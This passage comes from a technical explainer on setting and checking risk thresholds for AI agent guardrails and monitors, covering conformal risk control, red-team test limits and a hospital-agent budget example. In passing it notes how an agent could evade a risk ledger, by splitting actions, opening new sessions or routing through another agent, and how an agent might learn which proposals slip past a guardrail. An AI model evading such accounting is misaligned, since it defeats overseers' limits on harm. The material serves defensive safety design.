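ARIA's specification limits only the chance of causing harm, so an AI can't offset harm it causes by preventing harm elsewhere. This matters most when the people harmed are not the people helped. An AI that redirects ambulances might save ten patients but cause the death of one who would otherwise have lived. Subtracting the deaths expected without the AI from those expected with it gives nine fewer deaths, but under ARIA's specification the AI has caused one death.

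The chance of causing harm is also harder to measure. Each month the company can either move an archive or leave it, so it never sees both outcomes for the same archive. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) explains that even a randomised trial shows only how often patients do badly under each treatment, not how often the same patient would do worse under one than under the other. For the archive, loss rates of 0.0002 and 0.001 are compatible with any chance of causing harm between 0 and 0.0002. A causal model can narrow the range, but only with assumptions that no trial can test.

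Sawant and Stensrud also show that comparing options in pairs can lead to a worse result than the starting point. In their invented example, one in six untreated tuberculosis patients dies within a year, and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. A doctor who switches whenever a patient is at least as likely to benefit as to be worse off would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A guardrail that treats harm as a yes-or-no event avoids this problem, because switching is then at least as likely to help as to hurt exactly when the new option's harm probability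 is no higher. The problem can return if the guardrail compares several grades of harm this way.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is a reasonable baseline for the archive but a poor one for a car at full speed. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens et al., 2022) defines harm relative to a default action or policy, which need not be inaction, but gives no general method for choosing it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of well-being to distinguish harming someone from failing to help them. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default and therefore about whether anyone was harmed.

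An AI that watches hospital monitors at night might stay silent during a cardiac arrest. Its silence adds no risk compared with an idle AI, but a great deal compared with the nurse who used to watch the monitors. If the hospital let the nurse go because it had the AI, the nurse is the fairer baseline. The baseline in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is what would happen if nobody deployed the AI, including whatever people would go on doing themselves, so it would count the nurse's work.

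For single actions, a safe substitute is a more practical baseline. For example, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) compares sending an email with saving a draft. A contract fixes the substitutes in advance. Otherwise, the operator could pick a dangerous substitute after seeing the risk estimate, to make the proposed action look safe by comparison.

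An action's harm probability also depends on what the AI does afterwards. Suppose a database migration would corrupt data with probability 0.2 if the agent stopped halfway, but only 0.00001 if it finished. The first step creates this danger, and its harm probability could be either figure, depending on whether the agent goes on to finish. Every later step appears to reduce risk, because stopping midway is so dangerous. Chen's definition therefore requires a fixed assumption about what follows each action. For a migration, the company would do better to assess the whole job as one action and make sure that something can finish it if the agent fails.

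Measuring added risk against the world as it is can also allow too much risk. If two companies' chatbots would both explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, each adds almost no risk as long as the other is available. A regulator could avoid this by measuring both chatbots against a world with neither.

### The guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI paper

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* measures added risk in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The system has a Predictor, a model trained to estimate probabilities, and a guardrail that uses the Predictor's own harm estimates to decide whether to release each of its answers:

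1. The Predictor estimates the probability of the harm event if the system releases the answer.
2. It estimates the same probability if the system withholds that one answer and treats all other queries as usual.
3. The guardrail subtracts the log-odds without the answer from the log-odds with it, and counts any fall as zero.
4. If the rise is κ or more, the system withholds the answer. (The paper writes this limit as α.)

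With κ at 0.1, an answer that raises the harm probability from 0.001 to 0.0011 passes because the log-odds rise by 0.095, but one that raises it to 0.0012 fails because they rise by 0.18. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. The paper acknowledges that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action in place of silence.

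A different limit, A_safe, covers the whole deployment. It is the largest acceptable rise in the log-odds of harm from running the guarded system instead of one that never answers. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if the rise from its guarded deployment exceeds A_safe under the exact Bayesian posterior, which is the ideal that training aims for. The designers choose A_safe, and the paper recommends no value for either limit.

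### What the theorem proves

Theorem 5.26 concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. At every step of training,

P(Predictor is dangerous) ≤ R_shell × C_bad.

Before training, a Predictor's settings are random. If these untrained Predictors are grouped by loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the exact posterior, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C_bad, which is unrelated to the threshold C, is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R_shell were 10^-9 and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

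The proof shows that after training, the dangerous share of each group is at most R_shell × C_bad, so the average over all groups can't be higher. The value of this bound depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small, which the paper argues for without being able to compute either. It assumes that C_bad is finite, and argues that it should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

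The case for a small R_shell is that some harms require many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. If a random Predictor independently had a 1 per cent chance of making each necessary mistake, the chance of it making all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000, a figure the paper offers only as an illustration. The argument is of little use to the server company, because one wrong estimate can be enough to lose an archive. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, lists one-off honest mistakes among the things the safety case doesn't cover.

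The theorem doesn't derive κ and A_safe from each other. Both help determine which Predictors count as dangerous, since κ affects which answers the system releases and A_safe limits their combined effect. The paper separately assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within A_safe, and warns that the limit on individual answers doesn't guarantee this. A simpler result in the appendix, about a Predictor that gets ever closer to the posterior, needs the same assumption.

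The assumption could easily fail if κ is too loose. The exact posterior would then count as dangerous, and the Predictors closest to it most likely would too. R_shell would be near 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. So a designer still has to find a κ strict enough for A_safe. The paper suggests a fixed limit per answer or a running budget, but leaves the designer to establish the necessary link between single answers and the whole deployment.

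### From log-odds to probability

A rise of κ in the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^κ. When the baseline risk p0 is small, odds and probability are almost equal, so the new probability is about p0 × e^κ. The added risk is therefore about

p0 × e^κ − p0 = p0(e^κ − 1).

So the same κ permits very different amounts of added risk, depending on the baseline. The table compares a κ of 0.1 with the κ that would permit exactly the server company's limit of 3.3 × 10^-7:

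| Baseline risk p0 | Added risk permitted by κ = 0.1 | κ that permits 3.3 × 10^-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-10 | 5.8 |
| 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-7 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.00011 | 0.00033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0094 | 0.0000037 |

A fixed κ is strictest when harm is very unlikely and loosest when the situation is already dangerous. With a baseline harm probability of 0.1, one action could use almost the whole monthly budget of 0.01. With a baseline of 10^-9, the guardrail would reject an action that added a negligible 10^-9 to the probability of harm. Because a risk budget is a sum of probabilities, the limit should apply to added probability.

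One advantage of log-odds is that their rise barely changes if the estimator puts both small probabilities ten times too high, because the ratio between the probabilities stays correct. The difference between them would be ten times too large. A company could apply both limits and reject any action that exceeds either.

The paper also sets a floor for probabilities, to avoid infinite log-odds, and treats any lower probability as equal to the floor. With a floor of 10^-9, an action that raises the risk from 10^-15 to 10^-10 counts as no increase. The floor therefore allows every action a small absolute increase in risk, and whoever sets it should check that these increases together fit within the budget.

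### How small rises compound

If κ is 0.02 and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of the same harm event by 0.01, every answer passes. Together they raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. This raises a baseline risk of one in a million to 2.2 per cent, and a baseline risk of one in a thousand to 96 per cent.

The risk grows so fast because each answer adds to the risk left by the earlier ones, and a rise of 0.01 adds more when the risk is already higher. If each answer had instead added 1 per cent of the baseline risk, the total would have been only 11 times the baseline.

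One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Before each answer, the guardrail could compare the risk from everything released so far, including the new answer, with the risk from a system that had never answered. If A_safe were 0.5, it would release 49 of the answers and withhold the fiftieth. The estimator has to work out what today's risk would be if the AI had never run, because using a baseline recorded on the first day would count risk from other causes, such as aging disks, against the AI. This estimate gets harder to make the longer the AI has been changing things.

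It is also possible to derive κ from A_safe, with one change to the guardrail's comparison. Both estimates have to assume that the system stays silent after the current query. The risk after one answer is then the baseline for the next, and the separate rises add up to the total. With at most N answers, a limit of

κ = A_safe/N

keeps the whole deployment within A_safe. Chance events between answers don't break this bound. They can move the harm probability up or down, but the highest probability that an answer may lead to is a concave function of the probability before it, so averaging over such swings can't give a higher total than a steady course. The paper's own comparison assumes that the system goes on answering other queries, so the rises don't have to add up, as in the earlier example of the overloaded server.

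If the server company has a background risk of 0.001 and a budget of 0.01 for added risk, the total may reach 0.011, which makes A_safe about 2.41. Dividing this among 30,000 actions gives a κ of 0.00008. The first action could then add 8 × 10^-8 to the risk. If every action used its full allowance, the last could add 8.7 × 10^-7, about 11 times as much. There is no good reason to allow later actions more risk, and splitting the added probability equally, at 3.3 × 10^-7 per action, avoids this.

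A running total of added probability also works, and it doesn't require equal shares. Chen proves this for a version of the ledger described earlier that counts each action at a cautious upper estimate of its added risk over the safe substitute. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these estimates hold, and then the true added risks can't add up to more than the budget. In the example of the 1,000 answers, a budget of 0.01 would let through about 920 if the baseline risk were one in a million, but only about 240 if it were 0.001.

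Chen also shows how to stop an agent from reducing its charge by splitting up an action. The charge depends on the agent's total exposure before and after the action, so ten payments of $1,000 incur the same total charge as one of $10,000. This works only if the ledger counts all ten payments together. An agent might reset its recorded exposure to zero by opening a new session, relabeling the payments or sending them through another agent, so the contract has to rule out such resets.

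Neither Chen's ledger nor the 2026 guardrail credits the agent for reducing risk. If the agent moves the archive to the new disk and lowers the risk of loss by 0.0008, its budget stays the same. If its budget grew by 0.0008 instead, the agent could take more than 2,000 extra actions at the limit of 3.3 × 10^-7, and the company would lose the safety it had just gained.

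## Can the threshold be set and checked with data?

The methods so far need correct harm estimates, or at least some idea of how wrong the estimates might be. A company may be able to do without either if it has a list of past actions and knows which ones were harmful. It can test different thresholds on the list and count how much harm each would have let through. The estimator's output then only has to be a score that tends to be higher for more dangerous actions, not a correct probability.

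### Conformal risk control

The simplest such method with a proof comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The company chooses a target rate, r, and then sets the threshold C in four steps:

1. It collects n past actions. Each has a score from the estimator and a label that records whether the action was harmful.
2. For each candidate value of C, it counts the harmful actions with a score at or below C. Call this count K.
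3. It computes (K + 1) ÷ (n + 1), which is slightly higher than the observed rate, K ÷ n. The difference is a correction for having only a finite sample.
4. It chooses the largest C for which the corrected rate is at most r.

With 999 labelled actions and r = 0.01, the corrected rate is (K + 1) ÷ 1,000, so K can be at most 9. The threshold goes just below the tenth-lowest score among the harmful actions.

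The next proposed action then has a chance of at most r of being both harmful and accepted. To see why, suppose somebody knew that action's score and label. They could add it to the list and choose the largest threshold that lets through at most r × (n + 1) harmful actions out of all n + 1. If the order of the actions carries no information (statisticians call this exchangeability), the new action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that it is one of the harmful actions let through is at most r. The company doesn't know the new label, so it adds 1 to its count of harmful actions let through, as if the new action were one of them. Its threshold is therefore never looser than the one chosen by somebody who knew the label.

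If the same holds for each of the next N proposals, the expected number of harms is at most N × r, so the company can set r = B/N. This gives the pooled cut-off C* derived earlier, without requiring the estimator's probabilities to be right. As with C*, N counts all proposed actions, including those the guardrail rejects.

The phone guardrail *CORA* sets its threshold this way. One model scores each tap, swipe or text entry. If the score exceeds the threshold, a second model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or stop. The guardrail also fixes the user's goal at the start, so that text on the screen can't change it. On 150 tasks designed to lead to harm, CORA handled 80 per cent correctly, compared with 44 per cent for AutoGLM, an agent without a guardrail. But its harm rate was no lower, at 4.4 per cent compared with AutoGLM's 3.6. It intervened needlessly 19 per cent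 of the time on these tasks and 0.4 per cent of the time on 150 harmless ones.

The paper says that setting r to 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1 per cent, on average, of those the agent carries out, but its formula limits them as a share of all proposals, including those the guardrail rejects. If the guardrail accepted only a tenth of the proposals, up to 10 per cent of the accepted actions could be harmful. A risk budget needs the limit per proposal, but a user who relied on the paper's description could greatly underestimate the share of accepted actions that are harmful.

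### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Conformal risk control keeps the harm rate at or below r on average over all the lists of past actions that the company might have collected, but a single list can give a threshold with a higher rate. With 99 labelled actions and r at 0.01, K has to be zero, so the threshold goes just below the lowest score of any harmful action. If harmful proposals are fairly common, the threshold's true harm rate is above 0.01 for 37 per cent of possible lists, and for 5 per cent it is above 0.03. The company uses one threshold for everything, so the error from an unlucky list is shared across the whole deployment.

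*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) instead gives a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence. It treats every threshold as too lax until the data show otherwise:

1. Before looking at the labelled actions, the company lists its candidate thresholds, strictest first.
2. For each candidate, it computes a p-value, the chance of seeing so few harms if the true harm rate were r.
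3. It works through the list for as long as the p-value is at most δ and stops at the first failure. It then uses the last threshold that passed.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm rate of the chosen threshold is at most r. Testing many candidates doesn't weaken this guarantee, because a threshold with a harm rate above r can be chosen only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example of 99 actions without a harm, the p-value is 0.99^99, or 0.37. With δ at 0.05, no threshold passes, and the company would need 299 actions without a harm.

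Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, compared this with simpler rules. They used lightweight models that return a score for a yes-or-no decision instead of writing text, along with some standard classifiers. The tasks included spotting harmful prompts, hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system, unsafe agent runs and irrelevant search results. The limit applied to the share of errors among accepted inputs and ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. Across 47 pairs of model and dataset with six limits each, there were 282 cases:

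| How the threshold was set | Cases over the limit | Average excess, in percentage points | No threshold found, or nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the limit, taking scores at face value | 105 of 250 (42%) | 7.1 | 32 |
| Best result on past data, with no margin | 108 of 209 (52%) | 1.2 | 73 |
| Learn Then Test, with δ at 0.10 | 12 of 153 (7.8%) | 0.1 | 129 |

Taking scores at face value produced the worst failures, including one that exceeded a 5 per cent limit by 73 percentage points. It could also be stricter than necessary. When Messoudi and Mansar set a limit of 15 per cent and took the scores of a model called Jev at face value, the model accepted 69 per cent of the harmless prompts in one dataset. With Learn Then Test, it accepted 97 per cent and still met the limit.

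At the 5 per cent limit, Learn Then Test found a threshold for only 10 of the 47 pairs, partly because there were only 250 to 1,051 labelled examples for setting it. Improving the scorer by training one small model on about 10,000 examples raised the number of cases with a usable threshold from 13 to 31 out of 36.

Calibrating a threshold can't make up for a poor score. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested monitors that score a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They set the threshold with conformal risk control and with a stricter method whose guarantee holds with a stated confidence, and both kept false alarms within the limit. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset when they used a scorer trained for the task, but fewer than 80 per cent of the unsafe conversations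 in another when they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

The main experiments limited false alarms but set no limit on missed harms. A company protecting its customers' data would instead limit missed harms and accept however many false alarms result.

### Checking continuously

Learn Then Test needs a set of labelled actions fixed in advance. If the company repeated the test after every new action until a threshold passed, a bad threshold would have many chances to pass by luck. Anytime-valid methods account for this, so they allow continuous checking.

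Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, developed one for specialised language models in places such as hospitals and law firms. An automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and at most a share r of the released answers may be wrong. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, the method places a series of imaginary bets that the error rate is below r:

- The stake starts at 1. Each correct answer that the threshold would release multiplies it by 1 + b × r, where b is the size of the bet.
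- Each wrong answer that it would release multiplies the stake by 1 − b × (1 − r), which is a much larger change.
- If the true error rate is r or higher, the stake can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ.

When a stake does reach 1/δ, the company can start using that threshold. It always uses the most permissive threshold that has passed, and until one has, it releases nothing. (To cover all 15 thresholds, the method divides δ among them.)

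Khosravi and Huo tested this on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields. The new method's error rate stayed within the limit in all 480 runs. Conformal risk control also stayed within the limit, but it released nothing in 26 of 48 combinations of question set and limit. In live tests on five question sets, where the models kept learning between rounds, the new method never exceeded the limit in 100 runs. It also never exceeded it in 160 runs with the questions in a deliberately difficult order. But in 9 of the 16 setups behind those runs it never released an answer, although Khosravi and Huo describe it as a method that doesn't refuse.

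These tests used limits of 5 per cent or more, and the method would be hard to use with much stricter ones. With the limit r at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, the paper's formula for the size of the bet requires about 29,000 correct answers in a row before a single threshold passes, compared with 299 for Learn Then Test. Making r ten times smaller multiplies the 29,000 by 100. A larger bet would require fewer answers, but one wrong answer could lose the whole stake. The main theorem also lets the observed error rate exceed r by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers. After a billion answers, this allowance is still around 0.00003, or about three million times a limit of 10^-11.

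The method also needs quick feedback on whether each answer was right. A hospital can check a dosage against a rule immediately, but the server company may not notice a lost archive for months.

### The past has to resemble the future

All these methods limit the harm rate over many actions. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 proposals are harmless reads and one is a deletion that is certain to lose an archive. Accepting all of them meets a target rate of 0.0001, even though the deletion has a harm probability of 1. This is acceptable in principle under a budget on expected harms, but it does not protect the customer whose archive is lost. If deletions become ten times as common next month, the harm rate also rises tenfold.

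CORA can correct for some changes of this kind. If banking apps make up a larger share of real use than of the labelled data, CORA gives the labelled actions from those apps more weight. But reweighting can't help with kinds of action that never appear in the data. An attacker, or an agent that has learned which proposals get past the guardrail, will produce such actions.

The labels are another weak point. A company sees the results only of actions that its guardrail accepted. To raise the threshold safely, it has to find out what the rejected actions would have done, either by running them in a sandbox or by asking people to judge them. The people who labelled CORA's test tasks saw the screen and the proposed action but not what happened next. Their labels record whether an action looked harmful, so CORA's guarantee applies to harm as they judged it.

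A test that finds no harms also doesn't limit the harm rate elsewhere. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that harmful inputs may be almost absent from the test but very common in use. She compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The test prompts might resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

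### How many labelled actions are enough?

Even if the future resembles the past perfectly, very strict limits need enormous amounts of data. In the best case there are no harms among the accepted actions, so K is zero and the corrected rate in conformal risk control is 1 ÷ (n + 1). This has to be at most r, so

n ≥ 1/r − 1.

Learn Then Test needs (1 − r)^n to be at most δ. With δ at 0.05, this takes about three times as many actions:

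| Target rate r | Conformal risk control | Learn Then Test, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | about 30,000 |
| 3.3 × 10^-7 | about 3 million | about 9 million |
| 10^-11 | about 100 billion | about 300 billion |

Some of these failure rates are practical to test. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a standard of 0.0001 failures per item for robots that handle objects, which a warehouse could test in a few weeks. But testing a rate of 10^-11 would take more than 3,000 years if one action were labelled per second.

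Putting r = B/N into the formula gives n ≥ N/B − 1. With a budget of 0.01, the company needs about 100 times as many labelled actions as the deployment itself will take. For the server company, with 30,000 actions a month, that means 100 months, or more than eight years, without a loss among the actions that the threshold would accept. A company with a thousand times as many actions would still need 100 months, because it collects data a thousand times faster but its limit per action is also a thousand times stricter. With a looser budget of five minor losses a month, the server company needs only 5,999 labelled actions, which its agents produce in six days.

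The figures for Learn Then Test follow the "rule of three" from medical statistics. If there are no harms in n independent trials, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 0.05. Kaur applies this rule to tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to a standard set of 520 harmful prompts, the test shows only that its harm rate is below about 0.6 per cent. The largest of the eight test sets she examined has 2,100 items, so the same result would give a limit of 0.14 per cent. Finding at least one harm with 95 per cent probability takes about 3,000 prompts if the true rate is one in 1,000, and about 300,000 if it is one in 100,000.

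Many test prompts are also variations on the same template, so a tester learns less from them than from independent prompts. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts give only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

A test that finds no harm is still good evidence about common harms, but it is much weaker evidence about rare ones. A clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds that a model's harm rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent by about 14, but it divides the odds that the rate is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent by only 1.3.

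Software engineers have also run into this problem. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing can't establish the failure rates that aviation requires of critical software, because running one copy for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. They also rejected combining separately written versions and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

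Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument in the same year, about how far a good record can be trusted. If every possible harm rate was equally likely beforehand and n actions have gone by without harm, the chance of at least one harm in the next N actions is

N ÷ (n + N + 1).

After a month without harm, the chance of harm in the next month is therefore still about one half. Bringing it down to 1 per cent takes 99 months without harm, almost exactly what conformal risk control requires. Gaining more confidence sooner requires other evidence, such as how the system works, which is usually weak for a trained neural network.

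### Estimating harms too rare to observe

A company with too little data to measure the rate of harm directly can separately measure and multiply several larger probabilities, such as the share of actions that are dangerous, the guardrail's miss rate and the chance that a miss causes harm. In the earlier example of a billion actions, the miss rate had to be below one in 10,000. A company could check this with about 30,000 dangerous actions in a sandbox, provided the guardrail caught every one, instead of 300 billion ordinary actions. The test actions would have to resemble the dangerous actions the agent really proposes, and the company would need separate evidence on how often the agent proposes them.

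Better tests can also replace some of the data. Kaur considers a team of attackers who would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones. If they fail, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 harmless answers to shift the odds as much between a harm rate of 0.1 per cent and one of 0.05 per cent. But a developer has to try the attackers on models it knows are unsafe to learn how good they are, and Kaur says that almost no developers report such results.

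A third approach is to extrapolate from the most dangerous cases in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict how a model would respond to far more queries than they had tested:

1. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model produces a harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to each token it could write, so they could compute the probability of a specific answer directly, however small it was.
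2. They took the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Using a logarithmic scale for how rare such a query is and a double logarithmic scale for its harm probability, they fitted a straight line to the ten points.
3. They extended the line to rarer queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a harm probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a harm probability of about 0.002, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.017. So the risk can look very small in a test of 1,000 queries even though a much larger deployment would be dangerous.

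Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest harm probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

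These are useful warnings, but a forecast that is often wrong by more than a factor of ten can't support a precise threshold. The forecasts also extended at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones and that the trend among the ten worst test queries continues. A rare kind of failure that never came up in the test would make its forecasts unreliable.

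Importance sampling estimates the probability of rare harms by making them more common in the sample and then correcting for the change. A researcher generates answers with an altered, less safe version of the model and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10 per cent of the time and the original gives it with probability 10^-8, each occurrence counts as 10^-7. The average over many samples is 0.1 × 10^-7 = 10^-8, which matches the original model's probability, but the answer turns up about once in every ten samples instead of once in 100 million.

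In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 samples of this kind gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary samples for most queries in a benchmark of harmful requests. But 10,000 ordinary samples can't reliably measure probabilities much below one in 10,000, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the method is for much rarer harms. The method can also miss harmful answers that the altered model hardly ever gives, which makes the estimate too low without any warning.

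### Why a lower bound can only refute

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) avoids the uncertainty of sampling by computing a lower bound on the true probability of harm. A model's possible answers to a given prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of each answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The method searches the tree for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm because it includes only some of the harmful answers.

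To find harmful answers quickly, the search favours branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during known harmful answers. If this resemblance is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is lower but still valid.

One test prompted a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. With about 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and showed only that the harm probability was between 0 and 0.052, with 95 per cent confidence. With the same number of tokens, the search found harmful answers with a total probability of 4 × 10^-7, which is a lower bound on the harm probability. For a similar prompt and another model, Phi-4, the lower bound was 2 × 10^-14.

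The search would have refuted a developer's claim that the first model's harm probability on this prompt was below 3.3 × 10^-7. Nazeri and colleagues go further and conclude that a model can't be certified as safe once the search has found a harmful answer. That is right if "safe" means that harm is impossible. If it means that the harm probability is within a numerical limit, the finding rules out certification only when the lower bound exceeds that limit. The lower bound of 2 × 10^-14, for example, is compatible with a limit of 10^-11.

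But a search result that is compatible with a limit isn't evidence that the model meets it. If a search finds harmful answers with a total probability of 2 × 10^-14, the branches it didn't reach may contain others, so the true harm probability could be 10^-13 or 0.1. A search that found nothing would give a lower bound of zero, which is true of every model, however dangerous.

Establishing safety requires an upper bound, and the same tree could provide one in principle. The harm probability can't be higher than 1 minus the total probability of all the answers that a search has confirmed to be harmless. To get this bound below 10^-11, the search would have to confirm harmless answers that make up all but one part in 100 billion of the total probability. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10^640 possible answers of 128 tokens. Most are extremely unlikely, but their combined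 probability can easily exceed 10^-11. The bound would also cover only one prompt, and only harm that someone can recognise from the text, so the server company couldn't use it to check whether a backup will restore.

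## What does a full calculation look like, and what if almost nothing passes?

Suppose a company runs 100,000 instances of an agent that looks after hospital computer systems, and each instance takes 1,000 accepted actions a day. The company allows a 1 per cent chance per year that an action permanently destroys a hospital's patient records. These numbers are invented.

### Forty-six risky actions a year

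The company starts with an equal limit for every action:

1. The action count is N = 100,000 × 1,000 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^10.
2. The company sets aside 0.005, half of its budget, for the chance that the estimator fails in a way that no threshold can correct. This has to cover both shared blind spots (ε) and misleading data (δ).
3. It divides the other half equally, so C = 0.005 ÷ (3.65 × 10^10), or about 1.4 × 10^-13.

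To support that limit with 95 per cent confidence from records alone, the company would need about 600 years of its own actions without a loss, so it restricts the agent's permissions instead. The agent can read patient records but not change them, and it runs its commands in a sandbox with no route to the live systems. Suppose these restrictions keep the harm probability below 10^-14 for all but one action in a million. This could be reasonable if a loss would take two failures, each with a probability of 10^-7, because 10^-7 × 10^-7 = 10^-14. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the reserve of 0.005 must also cover a flaw that breaks both barriers at once.

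The company can now pool its budget:

1. The ordinary actions use at most 3.65 × 10^10 × 10^-14 = 0.000365.
2. That leaves 0.005 − 0.000365 = 0.004635 for the 36,500 risky actions, such as deleting or migrating a live database.
3. Each risky action can have a harm probability of 0.004635 ÷ 36,500, or about 1.3 × 10^-7.

This is nearly a million times looser than the equal limit, but it would still be hard for an estimator to meet. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a test in which 10,000 samples without an error gave a 95 per cent upper bound of 3.84 × 10^-4 on the error rate.

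Suppose the lowest harm probability that the estimator can certify for a risky action is 10^-4. No risky action then meets the limit of 1.3 × 10^-7. But the company can keep a ledger and ask how many actions at 10^-4 the remaining budget covers:

0.004635 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 46.

Across all 100,000 instances, the company can accept 46 risky actions a year, about one every eight days, and has to reject the other 36,454. With a bound of 3.84 × 10^-4, it could accept only 12.

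Even a bound of 10^-4 takes a lot of evidence to establish. A 95 per cent bound can have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, which is ten times the reserve. Cutting that chance to 0.5 per cent would take about 53,000 harmless test actions in a row, and the remaining chance of error would still use up the whole reserve.

### Which inputs matter most

The number of risky actions that the company can accept is

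(budget − reserve − total risk of ordinary actions) ÷ lowest probability the estimator can certify.

The table shows how the answer of 46 changes when one input is ten times lower or higher:

| Input | Value in the example | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability the estimator can certify | 10^-4 | 463 | 4 |
| Yearly budget | 0.01 | 0 | 946 |
| Reserve for estimator failure | 0.005 | 91 | 0 |
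| Risk of an ordinary action | 10^-14 | 49 | 13 |
| Number of actions | 3.65 × 10^10 | 49 | 13 |

A better estimator raises the answer in direct proportion. The answer falls to zero when the reserve equals the budget, because the company has no risk left to allocate. Doubling the budget to 2 per cent while keeping the reserve the same raises the answer to 146, more than triple its original value.

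Although the equal limit depends directly on the number of actions, that number matters little otherwise, because ordinary actions use only a small part of the budget as long as the restrictions work. If the risk per ordinary action rose from 10^-14 to 1.4 × 10^-13, these actions would use the whole budget.

The least realistic assumption is probably that the restrictions cover all but one action in a million. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it, often for something as routine as a network request. If 7.2 per cent of the hospital agent's actions fell outside its restrictions, there would be 2.6 billion of them a year, and the limit for each would be 1.8 × 10^-12, only 13 times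 looser than the equal limit. The company would have to sort the harmless network requests from the dangerous ones before pooling could help much.

### What the company can do about it

Each possible response changes a different part of the calculation:

| Response | What changes | Risky actions accepted in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46 of 36,500 |
| Run a tenth as many instances | N falls tenfold | 49 of 3,650 |
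| Narrow permissions to remove nine tenths of risky actions | Fewer risky proposals | 46 of 3,650 |
| Make actions reversible, with an undo that fails one time in 1,000 | Risk per action falls to 10^-7 | All 36,500 |
| Add an independent guardrail that misses 10 per cent of harmful actions | Risk per action falls to 10^-5 | 463 of 36,500 |
| Add a person who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful actions | Risk per action falls to 8.6 × 10^-5 | 53 of 36,500 |
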